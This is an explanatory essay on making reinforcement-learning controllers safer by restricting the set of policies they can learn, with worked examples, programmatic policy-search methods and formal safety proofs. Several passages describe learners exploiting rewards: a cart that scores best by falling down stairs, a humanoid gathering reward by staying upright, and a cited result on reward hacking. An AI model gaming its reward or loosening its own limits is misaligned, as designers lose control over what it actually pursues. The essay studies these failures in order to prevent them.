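# Restricting the hypothesis space by hand as a safety measure for learned controllers

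## What it means to limit the controllers a learner can produce

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts a rule that maps what a machine observes to what it does next. Engineers call this rule a controller, and machine-learning researchers call it a policy. In most current systems the rule is a neural network, whose thousands or billions of numerical weights can represent almost any behaviour, including unwanted behaviour.

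The hypothesis space of a learning method is the set of all controllers it can return. A designer can restrict this set before training starts, for instance by allowing only short programs in a small language, or only actions from a fixed list. The restriction is appealing as a safety measure because training cannot produce a controller outside the set, however long it runs and whatever the reward favours. The drawback is that a person has to set the limits, usually with a particular picture of the machine's surroundings in mind.

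### A cart in a corridor

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function that scores each action in each state, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

In an invented example, a delivery cart runs along a corridor of six squares, numbered 0 to 5. Square 0 is a staircase and square 5 is a loading bay, and a trip ends when the cart reaches either. The state is the square the cart is in. In squares 1 to 4, the available actions are moving one square left, moving one square right, and waiting. The cart loses 1 point every time step and gains 2 points when it reaches the bay.

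A controller for this cart assigns one action to each of four squares, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 of them (leaving aside controllers that act at random or remember earlier steps). Learning is a search through that set. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, write the search as

$$\arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{k+1}\right]$$

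Here π is a policy, R is the reward at each step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less (it is 1 for the cart). The sum is the return. Π is the hypothesis space, and a restriction changes only this part of the formula.

The best of the 81 controllers goes right in squares 2, 3 and 4, and left in square 1. Reaching the bay from square 1 takes four steps, for a return of −4 + 2 = −2, while falling down the stairs ends the trip after one step, for a return of −1. The learner has worked as intended, but the designer forgot to penalize breaking the cart.

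### Two places to set a limit

One remedy is to restrict the form of the controller. A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small programming language for one kind of task, and its grammar fixes which programs a person or learner can write. Suppose the cart's language allows only programs of the form "if the square number is at least k, do A, otherwise do B". This gives 21 distinct controllers. Designing a DSL means choosing its primitives and control operators. Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, describe this choice as a compromise between making the language rich enough to express the best policies and keeping it simple enough that people can read and verify the programs and an algorithm can learn them.

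A person who knows more about the task can narrow the set of possible controllers further with a sketch, which is a partial program or a cut-down grammar whose gaps the learner fills. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) defines learning as the search for the highest-reward program that a sketch permits, and uses a sketch to limit a simulated race car's controller to switching between standard feedback rules. For the cart, a sketch might fix the last part of the pattern as "otherwise go right", which leaves seven controllers.

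The other remedy restricts the controller's outputs but not its inner form. The designer can fix an action vocabulary, a list of the actions or skills the controller may choose from. A mask removes actions from that list in particular states. A shield, which engineers compute from a model and a safety specification, removes or replaces unsafe actions as the controller runs. A mask that removes "left" in square 1 leaves 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 controllers, and the controller can still be implemented as a neural network of any size.

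The grammar cuts the space from 81 controllers to 21, but seven of the 21 still drive from square 1 into the staircase, and one of those seven is still the highest-scoring controller. The mask removes far fewer controllers and leaves none that falls. The seven-controller sketch is also safe, but only because its author already knew where the stairs were. The size of a hypothesis space is therefore a poor guide to its safety, which depends on whether the restriction separates the harmful controllers from the rest. A designer who chooses the restriction for readability may not achieve that separation.

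A DSL has a further effect that is easy to overlook: it limits what the controller can observe. In the language for the Karel grid world, which Rajabpour and colleagues examine, programs sense their surroundings only through functions such as one that checks whether the next cell is clear. A fact that no function reports cannot influence any program. The cart's language mentions square numbers and nothing else, so none of its 21 programs can stop for a person standing in the corridor. (A controller with a partial view of the state faces what the literature calls a partially observable MDP, and its policy may then draw on the whole history of observations.)

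Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, illustrate how the choice of terms affects what a learner can learn. In their example, a learner must predict which blocks will stay on a table, after seeing a small blue cube stay and a small red sphere roll off. Stability depends on shape, but a learner that relies on size and colour may conclude that small blue blocks are stable, and it will then be wrong about a small blue sphere. If its language has no term for shape, it cannot express the correct rule, and more examples will not help until someone adds such a term.

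### Excluding a controller and discouraging it

Both remedies are hard limits that make some controllers unavailable. A designer can also leave every controller available and make some less attractive, usually with a penalty. Machine-learning researchers have long discussed both approaches as forms of bias. In a 1980 report on the need for biases in learning, Tom Mitchell defined bias as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another, other than strict consistency with the examples. This definition covers both exclusions and preferences. Gordon and desJardins divided bias into two kinds. A representational bias fixes the language and its primitive terms, and so the hypothesis space, while a procedural bias fixes the order in which the learner searches that space, for example simple hypotheses first. They call a representational bias strong if it leaves a small space and correct if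 the space contains the right answer. A strong bias may not provide much safety, as with the cart's grammar, and it may exclude the right answer, as with the blocks.

Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, identified the characteristic failure of a fixed language, which is that the learner may be unable to learn the right concept because the language cannot describe it. Their example was a program learning when to apply a certain method of integration. The method works for odd powers of the cosine, but the program's language had terms only for integers and real numbers, not for odd integers. They proposed letting the system extend its own language. This makes sense for a program doing calculus, but it is more worrying when the language is also the safety measure, because the system would be loosening its own restrictions.

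A penalty can instead fail by being too small. If the cart's designer subtracts half a point for a fall, the fall scores −1.5, which is still better than −2, so the best controller still takes the stairs. Any penalty above 1 reverses the order, but the designer has to get the figure right, and the cart may fall a number of times while it learns. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as the general pattern with soft constraints, where the learner can explore every action regardless of safety and usually settles on a safer policy, but without any formal guarantee. They add that a penalty has the advantage of needing no explicit model of the environment, because the learner discovers dangers by encountering them, whereas a provable hard limit needs a model that covers everything relevant to safety.

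*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) describes three safety levels: a system is encouraged to satisfy a constraint (soft), satisfies it with a stated probability, or always satisfies it (hard). It adds that these levels are often mixed in practice, with limits on a robot's motors typically hard, while limits on its position can be soft. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision, and recommends combining hard filters at run time with softer reward shaping during training.

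If the aim is only to predict well on new data, the argument for preferences over exclusions is a good one. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, holds that restrictions on the hypothesis space are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, and that a learner should combine a very flexible space with a soft preference for simple solutions. In one demonstration Wilson fitted curves with polynomials. A fifteenth-order polynomial, with a penalty that grew with the order of each term, matched or beat both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalised fifteenth-order one at every size of data set. The supporting theory includes a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

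$$\frac{R(h) - \hat{R}(h)}{\Delta} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{-\ln\big(\delta \, P(h)\big)}{2n}}$$

R(h) is the expected error of a hypothesis h, R̂(h) is its average error on n independent examples, Δ is the range of the error, and P(h) is the weight given to h before seeing any data. The bound does not include the size of the hypothesis space. Excluding h is the extreme case, where P(h) is zero and the bound is infinite. If P(h) is positive, however small, its effect on the bound shrinks as n grows.

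That last property is useful in prediction because enough evidence can overturn a mistaken preference. But it means the argument does not apply to the staircase, where a designer who wants to rule out a fall needs a rule that no amount of reward can outweigh. The bound also concerns average error on data like the training data, and a controller with a low average error can still do something disastrous in one rare state.

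### Whether the risk goes away or moves

Supporters of restriction argue that people can inspect a limited space, reason about it and remove bad behaviour from it in ways they cannot with a large neural network. With 21 programs, a person can read them all and delete the seven that fall. Real languages permit far more programs, often infinitely many, but a weaker form of the argument still holds. Verma and colleagues say that a policy language prunes undesired policies from the search and lets standard program-verification tools check the result, while Shabadi and colleagues say that verifying big neural networks is computationally infeasible. A theoretical result also supports restriction, by showing that ruling out reward hacking (a learner raising its measured reward at the expense of what the designer wanted) requires a limited set of policies.

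The opposing view is that restricting the hypothesis space only moves the danger into the designer's primitives, the specification (the formal statement of what counts as safe), and the environment model (the mathematical description of how the world responds to actions). *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), the classic statement of this view, comes from software verification. It begins with the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, which on October 5, 1960 indicated a large Soviet missile attack because its radar was reflecting off the risen moon. In Smith's view, a proof that the program met its specification would probably not have helped, because the designers' model did not include such reflections.

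A specification can be inadequate even when nothing unexpected happens. Smith imagines a program that must split a number C into factors A and B, with the specification that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. It meets the specification for every input but is useless. The cart's specification has the same problem, because a controller that waits forever in every square satisfies "never enter square 0".

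The philosopher James Fetzer took the strictest view of what proof can establish. His 1988 article *Program verification* argues that deductive proof suits algorithms, which are logical structures, but not programs, which are causal models of them, so a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that this argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. All models simplify, including Newton's, and people still use them to land on the moon. Paulson adds that the evidence suggests bugs do not turn up in the verified parts of verified systems.

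Paulson's and Smith's points are compatible, and together they favour a version of the second view. If proof removes the errors from the code it covers, the remaining failures will concentrate in the proof's assumptions. Restricting the learner can still be worthwhile, because a written assumption about a staircase is easier to check than a million weights, and Smith grants that attempting a proof often exposes confusion in the model. But each restriction has to be judged by how many assumptions it needs and whether anyone can test them.

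### Three strengths of guarantee

Much confusion in this area comes from treating a theorem about one thing as a theorem about another. In 1989, reviewing the dispute over Fetzer's article, the logician Jon Barwise called one form of this mistake the "Fallacy of Identification", the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models. Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* separates the correctness of a program from the correctness of a whole system in its surroundings, and both from the question of whether the model fits. Applied to controllers, these distinctions give three strengths of guarantee.

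The cart's controller never outputs "left" in square 1. Anyone can confirm this by reading the program, and it stays true whatever the corridor is like. It assumes that the computer runs the program as written, but Barwise judges models of computers to be better than average.

The cart never reaches square 0, but this is a fact about the program in an environment model, because it depends on the transition function as well as the program. If each move shifts the cart exactly one square, a cart in squares 2 to 4 can get no lower than square 1, and the program never moves the cart left from square 1. "The square number is at least 1" is therefore an invariant, a condition that stays true at every later step once it is true.

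The guarantee about the world is that the real cart does not fall down the stairs. If the floor is wet and the cart sometimes slides one square too far, a move left from square 2 can end on the staircase. The cart could then fall and break even though the other two guarantees still hold, because the invariant is a theorem about a dry corridor.

The designer can respond by widening the model. Krasowski and colleagues require a conformant model, one that over-approximates the uncertainties of the real system and covers every aspect relevant to safety. If the cart's model allows for a slide of one extra square, the mask must also remove "left" in square 2, which leaves 36 of the original 81 controllers. Some of the 18 newly excluded controllers would have been harmless on a dry floor. The new mask would still fail if the cart slid two extra squares.

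Further proof cannot close that gap. Barwise notes that we usually cannot prove that a model fits, only gather evidence by using it, and that modelling an environment with people in it is far harder than modelling a computer. Smith points out that simulation does not close the gap either, because a simulator is built from a model. Ten thousand simulated trips on a dry floor test the controller against the model, not the real floor. This matters a good deal for reinforcement learning, where controllers often do much of their training in simulators. Even the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full proof of its functions, run tests. Paulson reports that these tests cover the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations it leaves out, and whether the kernel's interface is the one its designers meant to specify.

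## Learning a controller as a program in a small language

The delivery cart's language allows 21 programs, so a learner can try them all. A language rich enough to drive a car allows infinitely many, so the learner needs a search method. The standard example is the 2018 work of Verma and colleagues on a simulated racing car. Their method is outdated as a way to get a good controller, because language models now write far more capable ones, but it is still the clearest case to study. The grammar and the learned program are both short, and the researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered.

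### The race-car grammar

The car drives in the practice mode of TORCS, a racing simulator. This mode leaves out race strategy such as pit stops. At every time step, the controller reads 29 sensors and sets one number for steering and one for acceleration.

The underlying policy language has constants, basic arithmetic and operations for looking back through past sensor readings. A type system rejects malformed programs, such as one that looks up a reading from before the record begins. The sketch restricts this language to the grammar below. In the simplified notation used here, h_i[−1] is the newest reading of sensor i, and h_i[−2] is the one before it.

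```
P  →  ε − h_i[−1]
I  →  sum of (ε − h_i) over the last five readings
D  →  h_i[−2] − h_i[−1]
C  →  c1·P + c2·I + c3·D
B  →  c0 + c1·h_1[−1] + … + cm·h_m[−1] > 0  |  B or B  |  B and B
E  →  C  |  if B then E else E
```

The first four lines describe a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard feedback rule in engineering. It is meant to hold a sensor reading at a target value ε. P is the current error. I is the sum of recent errors, so a small error that persists eventually produces a response. D is the change in the error since the last step, and damps the reaction when the reading is already moving towards the target. C combines the three with adjustable weights.

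B is a condition that holds when a weighted sum of the newest readings is above zero. Conditions can be joined with "and" and "or". E is the whole program, which is either a single PID controller or a choice between two smaller programs, each of which may branch again. The experiments allowed up to five nested choices.

The person has already decided that the car will switch between PID controllers, and the learner has to find the sensors, the conditions and the constants. That decision builds in substantial engineering knowledge, but it does not rule out a crash. The grammar permits a steering rule with positive weights, which brings the car back to the middle of the track, but it also permits the same rule with negative weights, which drives the car off the road. The cart's grammar likewise permitted programs that make the cart fall down the stairs.

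### Searching with a neural network as the guide

The 2018 algorithm, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), searches for a program that imitates a neural network that already drives well. Imitation is an easier target than reward. Changing a program slightly, racing it, and keeping the change if the reward rises works badly, because the total reward over a lap can jump irregularly between similar programs.

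1. Train a neural network to drive, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). The grammar does not apply to this network. Record the sensor readings and actions from one of its laps.
2. Enumerate program templates that the sketch allows, meaning programs with blanks where the numbers go. Fill in the blanks so that each program imitates the network, race the resulting programs, and start from the one with the highest reward.
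3. Race the current program for a lap. For each situation it meets, look up what the network would have done, and add the pair to the record.
4. Generate variants of the current program by blanking out its numbers, deleting some of its parts and regrowing them by the rules of the sketch, shorter versions first.
5. Fit the numbers in each variant and keep the closest imitation of the network. Return to step 3, and stop when the reward no longer improves.

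The fitting in step 5 uses Bayesian optimisation, which models how the score depends on the numbers and uses the model to decide which values to try next. The quantity it minimises is

$$\sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \lVert e'(h) - e_{\mathcal{N}}(h) \rVert$$

where e′ is the candidate program, e_N is the network, and 𝓗 is the set of recorded sensor histories.

Step 3 addresses a weakness of imitation. A competent network never steers at a wall, so a record of its own laps doesn't show what to do when a car is about to hit one. An unfinished program may well get into that position, which is where the network's output is most needed.

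The network is used only to learn the program. It does not run in the finished car, so flaws in its driving matter only where the program has copied them.

### What the search found, and what the sketch contributed

On Aalborg, the harder of the two training tracks, NDPS found this program for the accelerator:

```
if  −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
then  3.97·(0.44 − RPM) + 0.01·Σ(0.44 − RPM) + 48.79·(previous RPM − RPM)
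else  3.97·(0.40 − RPM) + 0.01·Σ(0.40 − RPM) + 48.79·(previous RPM − RPM)
```

TrackPos is the car's distance from the centre line and RPM is the engine speed, both on normalised scales. The program's target engine speed is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise.

In an invented example, the car is centred and the engine is steady at 0.42, so the program outputs about 0.08, a gentle push. If the engine has instead just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the last term contributes −0.49 and the program eases off, although the engine is still below its target. The steering program for the same track is a single PID controller that holds TrackPos at zero.

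The two programs together use 2 of the 29 sensors. The grammar offered all 29, so the search, which is biased towards short programs, excluded the other 27. Anyone can see which sensors the car ignores by reading the programs, which would be difficult with a large network.

Verma and colleagues then reran the synthesis, leaving out one component at a time. The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds. "None" means that twelve hours of search produced no program that could finish the race.

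| Controller | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network (DDPG) | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS, complete | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Without if-then-else | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Without the network as guide | 2:07.09 | none |
| Without adding new situations | none | none |
| Without the sketch | none | none |

Without the sketch, the search failed on both tracks, even though the full policy language contains every program the sketch allows, including the ones that won. The search needed the hand-written structure, and the learner completed a design that a person had mostly chosen. The branching mattered much less, saving four hundredths of a second on the easier track and about six seconds on Aalborg.

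The restriction also made the program slower than the network, by about 13% on CG-Speedway-1 and about 45% on Aalborg. But it let the researchers prove simple properties of the program, which also completed laps on unfamiliar tracks.

### Moving between network and program

NDPS imitates a fixed network, so it may miss the best program in the language if that program drives quite differently from the network. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) addressed this with an algorithm called PROPEL, which alternates between network and program controllers.

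PROPEL starts from a program π and trains a neural correction f so that the combined controller π(s) + λf(s) drives better than π alone. The program stays fixed while f learns, and λ keeps the correction small. Ordinary reinforcement learning can improve f by following gradients, which show how to adjust each weight, whereas a program with branches may have no usable gradient. The algorithm then projects the improvement back into the language by searching for a new program that imitates the combined controller, drops the correction, and repeats.

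The accompanying theory bounds how far PROPEL's programs fall short of the best one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar{J}_T\big] \;\le\; J(\pi^*) + O\big(\beta + \sigma\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{proj}} + 1/T}\,\big)$$

J is the expected cost of a controller, T is the number of rounds, J̄_T is the average cost of the programs from those rounds, σ and β measure the noise and the bias in the gradient estimates, and ε_proj is the error of the imitation step. The result assumes that J is convex, roughly that it has a single valley, over the combined space of controllers. Since π* is the best program in the language, the bound implies that the search will do nearly as well as that program, but not that the language contains a good or safe one.

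The experiments covered five TORCS tracks with 25 random seeds each. The DDPG network and NDPS had identical crash rates on every track, as one would expect if a program copies a teacher that cannot finish. On Alpine-2, the hardest track, both crashed in 92% of runs, while PROPEL crashed in 16% and had a median lap of 257 seconds.

For PROPEL, a person supplies the language, a library of PID controllers and a simple hand-written controller as the starting point. The starting point matters, because PROPEL failed on several tracks when the researchers started it from a trained network instead. The hand-written controller was very slow, taking 403 seconds to lap Alpine-2, but it never crashed on any track. Learning optimised for speed and position on the track, which made the controller much faster but introduced crashes on all five tracks, at rates between 4% and 16%. The hand-written and learned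 controllers were all short programs in the same language, so the language did not prevent the crashes.

### Learning the structure by gradient

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, do without the teacher network. Their grammar is smaller than the racing one: a program is either an action or "if B then one thing, else another", where B tests whether a weighted sum of state features is above zero. For CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, the learned program has one condition:

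$$-0.16 - 0.31 f_0 - 2.1 f_1 - 6.6 f_2 - 2.3 f_3 > 0$$

The features are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. If the condition holds, the cart moves left; otherwise, it moves right. This program gets the maximum score of 500.

To learn programs using gradients, the method gives each possible program structure a probability and replaces each hard condition with a smooth one, so the controller during training is a weighted mixture of many programs. An earlier method, π-PRL, trained such a mixture and then kept only the most probable program, which could severely reduce performance. In a maze task for a simulated four-legged robot, the score dropped from 363 to −506 when the program was extracted, and further training raised it only to −224.

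DiPRL adds a penalty on the entropy of the structure probabilities, a measure of how undecided the mixture still is. As training goes on the mixture settles on one program, and little remains to throw away. If H is the remaining entropy, γ the discount factor, and Δ the largest difference in value between the discarded and the retained parts, then Hu and colleagues show that extraction changes the expected return by at most

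$$\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}\,H$$

This covers only the choice of structure. Replacing the smooth conditions with hard ones can also hurt performance. On a hurdling task, π-PRL had almost no entropy left before extraction, but its score still fell from 250 to −849.

DiPRL scored 220 in the maze and 724 on the hurdles, while a neural policy trained with PPO scored −657 and −780. PPO is a weak baseline here because it is known to struggle on these two tasks. On a key-and-door puzzle, DiPRL scored 0.95 and PPO scored 0.97. All the figures come from three runs per task.

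"Learning the structure" here means only choosing how many conditions to nest, up to a maximum of six, because the depth of a program fixes its shape in this grammar. The person supplies that limit, the if-else form, the linear conditions and the features. Hu and colleagues also warn that a short program can still misbehave, and that people may trust it too much because they can read it.

*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) also uses human knowledge, in this case for factory scheduling. Its language describes the state of the factory with concepts that people built from their knowledge of the domain. The method searches jointly over program structures and constants, again without a neural guide.

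### Language models as programmers

A language model can replace much of the blind search because it was trained on a great deal of code. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, had GPT-4 draft programs for the Karel grid world. GPT-4 often made grammatical mistakes when it wrote Karel's small language directly, and on one task only 30% of its programs were valid. Asking it to write restricted Python first and then convert the result raised the figure to 99%.

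A simpler algorithm then improved the drafts by hill climbing. It replaced a random piece of a program with a new piece generated from the grammar, and kept the change if the new program scored better. On a task where the robot must find a key in one room to reach a goal in another, hill climbing found a solution within about 500,000 program evaluations. Most earlier methods still earned only half the reward after a million. Asking GPT-4 to revise its own programs, with no hill climbing, stopped helping after about two rounds.

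A person still writes the language, an explanation of Karel's rules, and a plain-English description of each task. A draft still runs only if it translates into the language's grammar.

That changed in 2026, when the most capable systems dropped the small language. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, keep the division of labour from NDPS, in which one process proposes the structure and another fits the numbers, but the structure is now ordinary Python. For simulated robots, the language model writes a list of features φ, such as body posture or a timing signal, and a random search fits a matrix W that turns them into motor commands:

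$$\pi(o,t) = \mathrm{clip}\big(W\,\hat{\phi}(o,t),\ a_{\min},\ a_{\max}\big)$$

Here o is the observation, t the time step and φ̂ the rescaled features. The clipping keeps each command within the motor's range and is the only hard limit on the output. The person now chooses only the observations, the instructions and the reward. A two-legged "cheetah" with this kind of controller ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps. The humanoid robot's reward was slightly misspecified, so it collected most of its reward by staying upright and typically ended slightly behind its starting point.

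Wei, Ali and colleagues report some of the strongest results so far in *ControlHarbor* (2026). They gave three of Anthropic's Claude models an hour per session to write a controller as a single Python file, with neural networks and gradient-based learning forbidden. A controller counted as matching reinforcement learning on a walking robot if it covered a set distance and earned at least 90% of a trained network's return. One of nine sessions succeeded on a one-legged hopper, three of nine on a two-legged walker and three of nine on a humanoid. The best humanoid controller scored 6,315 against the network's 5,579. Each network was trained only once, so the exact margins mean little, but the loss of performance seen in the 2018 race-car program is clearly no longer inevitable. The researchers also report that the method in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026),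 which searches directly among explicit control programs, matched or beat deep reinforcement learning on 10 of 13 problems.

The three humanoid controllers fell over when the researchers weakened the robot's motors by 20%. When the task description required robustness as well as speed, two of nine sessions produced a controller that could cope with the weaker motors. People still write the specification, and it determined what the agents tried to achieve.

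The agents could write any control law that did not use neural networks or gradients. In 199 sessions on the legged robots, every controller they submitted belonged to a design family already in the textbooks. Their choices were nearly as narrow as a hand-written sketch would have made them, but the agents preferred these designs and were not restricted to them. A proof cannot rely on that preference, and a different model might choose differently.

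Longer tasks lead to longer programs. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, Gallego (2026) had coding agents develop a C program for Craftax, a survival game with nine floors and up to 100,000 actions per episode. When the agents saw only the results of whole episodes, the program reached the last floor in 0.29% of test worlds. Gallego then gave them finer feedback, including the ability to restart from saved positions and see whether a change helped the rest of the episode, and the figure rose to 50.49%. Gallego supplied the objectives, the testing machinery and each kind of feedback, but did not restrict the program to a small grammar.

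To make the program reusable, Gallego had agents split a later version of it into a fixed part, containing maps, skills and models of the game, and a strategy of 149 ordered rules. The split version chose the same action as the original at all of the roughly 15.6 million test decisions. One of the coding agents designed the small language for those rules, a task that was the human's main contribution in 2018. Anyone who wants to use an agent-designed language as a safety limit has to check the language's design as well as the programs written in it.

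## Proving properties of a learned program, and reading it

A proof can cover situations that were never tested, while a fast lap shows only that a program worked in the situations that came up on that lap. Short programs are well suited to proof because, unlike large networks, they translate almost line by line into logical formulas.

### How a verifier looks for a counterexample

Suppose the delivery cart runs the program "if the square number is at least 2, go right, otherwise go left". Write s for the current square, m for the move and s′ for the next square. Three formulas then describe the program, the corridor and the failure:

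```
program    (s ≥ 2 → m = 1)  and  (s < 2 → m = −1)
corridor   s′ = s + m
failure    1 ≤ s ≤ 4  and  s′ = 0
```

The arrow means "implies". A solver searches for values of s, m and s′ that make all three lines true. Here it finds s = 1, m = −1 and s′ = 0, which describe the cart falling down the stairs and are a counterexample to the claim that the program is safe. If the designer changes "go left" to "wait", no values fit all three lines. By showing this, the solver proves that the program is safe on every square.

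A person can check four squares by hand, so the method is mainly useful when the variables are speeds or angles, which take infinitely many values. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), such as Z3, combine case analysis with algebra and can rule out a range of values in one step.

Verma and colleagues used symbolic verification to prove that their race-car programs behave smoothly. If the engine-speed reading has changed by less than 0.006 in total over the last six readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. For a steering program, if the track position has changed just as little, the command changes by at most 0.11.

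A reader can check the 0.49 by hand against the accelerator program. The term that reacts to changes in engine speed contributes at most 48.79 × 0.006, or about 0.293, and the term that reacts to the current error contributes about 0.024. The car may also leave the narrow central band between two steps, which switches the target from 0.44 to 0.40 and shifts the command by another 0.161. The total is about 0.478. A third of that comes from the if-then-else, which a person skimming the program might overlook.

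### Provable properties and relevant ones

Verma and colleagues also proved bounds on the commands themselves. If engine speed lies between 0 and 1 and track position between −1 and 1, the acceleration command stays between −54.53 and 53.03, and the steering command between −101.08 and 101.08. They call these bounds "not very useful" in this setting, because the simulator clips every command to a range of its own. They wanted to show that such proofs are possible and might matter in other settings.

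The smoothness bound is more informative. It is consistent with measurements from a race on CG-Speedway-1, where the standard deviation of the steering commands was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the neural network. But the bound does not establish whether the car stays on the road. Reversing the signs in the steering rule makes the car drive off the road, yet the reversed rule satisfies the same bound because every change in the command keeps its size.

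Neither property refers to the road because neither formula includes a model of how the car moves. A proof about crashes needs such a model, which makes the proof harder and gives the designer more chances to make a mistake.

### A braking proof in full

*Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) models a car as a hybrid program, which combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. The car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if some test succeeds. It then moves for at most a fixed reaction time before deciding again. Choosing the test is the hard part. Platzer notes that a simple speed limit is not enough for most purposes, and that systems are rarely safe without a bound on the reaction time.

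Let a car travel at speed v towards a wall at distance d. It brakes at b, accelerates at up to a, and makes a new decision at least every τ seconds. Braking from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres. Accelerating is acceptable only if the car could still stop after a full interval τ of the hardest acceleration. In that interval it covers vτ + aτ²/2 and reaches the speed v + aτ, so the condition is

$$d \;\ge\; v\tau + \frac{a\tau^2}{2} + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

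Expanding the square turns the last term into v²/(2b) + (a/b)(vτ + aτ²/2), and collecting terms gives

$$d \;\ge\; \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(\frac{a}{b} + 1\right)\left(\frac{a\tau^2}{2} + v\tau\right)$$

With v = 20 m/s, b = 8 m/s², a = 2 m/s² and τ = 0.1 s, the right-hand side is 25 + 1.25 × 2.01, or 27.51 metres. The car needs 25 metres to stop and another 2.51 because it might spend the next tenth of a second accelerating. At 27 metres the test forbids acceleration. A car that accelerated anyway would be 24.99 metres from the wall a tenth of a second later, would need 25.50 metres to stop, and would hit the wall at about 2.9 m/s.

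The safety proof uses the invariant d ≥ v²/(2b), meaning that the car always has room to stop.

1. The invariant holds at the start by assumption. No controller can save a car that starts too close.
2. If the car brakes for t seconds, it covers vt − bt²/2 metres, and its stopping distance shrinks by exactly the same amount. Both sides of the invariant fall together, so it still holds.
3. If the test succeeds, the car may accelerate at any rate α between −b and a, for any time t up to τ. The room it needs is vt + αt²/2 + (v + αt)²/(2b). This never decreases as α or t grows, so the worst case is α = a and t = τ, and the test was built for that case. (The model does not let the car reverse, so a car that comes to rest stays there.)

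Every decision therefore preserves the invariant, so it holds at all times. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, neither is d, so the car never passes through the wall.

Nothing in the argument depends on how the program picks α. The proof therefore covers every program of this form:

```
if    d ≥ v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)·(aτ²/2 + vτ)
then  accelerate at [anything], clipped to between −b and a
else  brake at b
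```

The car will stop in time whether the learner fills the gap with a PID controller, a very long program, a neural network or even a rule that accelerates harder as the wall gets closer. This is because the designer has put the physics into the one line that the learner cannot change. The proof assumes that the brakes deliver b, which they may not do on a wet road. The racing grammar did not guarantee safety in this way, because it fixed the form of the program without reference to the track.

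*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) contains a comparable theorem for a vehicle that must stop before a critical position, checked with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The model does not specify what acceleration the rest of the vehicle requests, so the proof covers "a wide variety of designs". *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) extends the braking case to a model with an unknown quantity that varies with position. The controller maintains an upper bound on this quantity, and the proof must also show that the bound rises at least as fast as the quantity can.

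A faulty controller can have a machine-checked safety proof. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) constructs a controller whose test leaves out the stopping distance and requires only vτ + aτ²/2, the distance covered before the next decision. For the car above, the test requires 2.01 metres instead of 27.51. The prover accepts the safety theorem because the model assumes at every cycle that the obstacle is at least one stopping distance away.

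For example, the faulty controller may accelerate when the car is 26 metres from the wall. A tenth of a second later, the car is 23.99 metres away and can no longer stop in time. The model then discards this run because it violates the assumption, so the proof doesn't cover the crash. The assumption would be reasonable as a condition on the starting state, but repeating it at every cycle assumes what the controller is supposed to ensure.

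### Finding invariants for learned programs

A person who understands braking can write down the invariant above. But when a search produces the program, there may be no one who knows in advance why it works, so a tool has to look for the proof.

The simplest approach is to follow the program for a limited number of steps instead of looking for a general invariant. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) does this with decision trees that imitate a neural network. The training method, VIPER, gives extra weight to states where a wrong action would have serious consequences. One tree, with 31 nodes, controls the paddle in a simplified version of Pong, where the ball bounces off three walls and the paddle guards the fourth side.

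A state in this game has five numbers: the ball's position and velocity, each in two dimensions, and the paddle's position. The tree and the physics together act as a linear function within each of a finite number of regions, which solvers handle well. The ball's vertical speed is at least 1 and the screen is 20 units high, so a ball that starts in the upper half should be back there within 40 steps. Bastani and colleagues wrote the 40 steps as one long formula and had Z3 search for a starting state from which the ball does not return. If there is none, the same argument applies after each return, so the paddle never misses.

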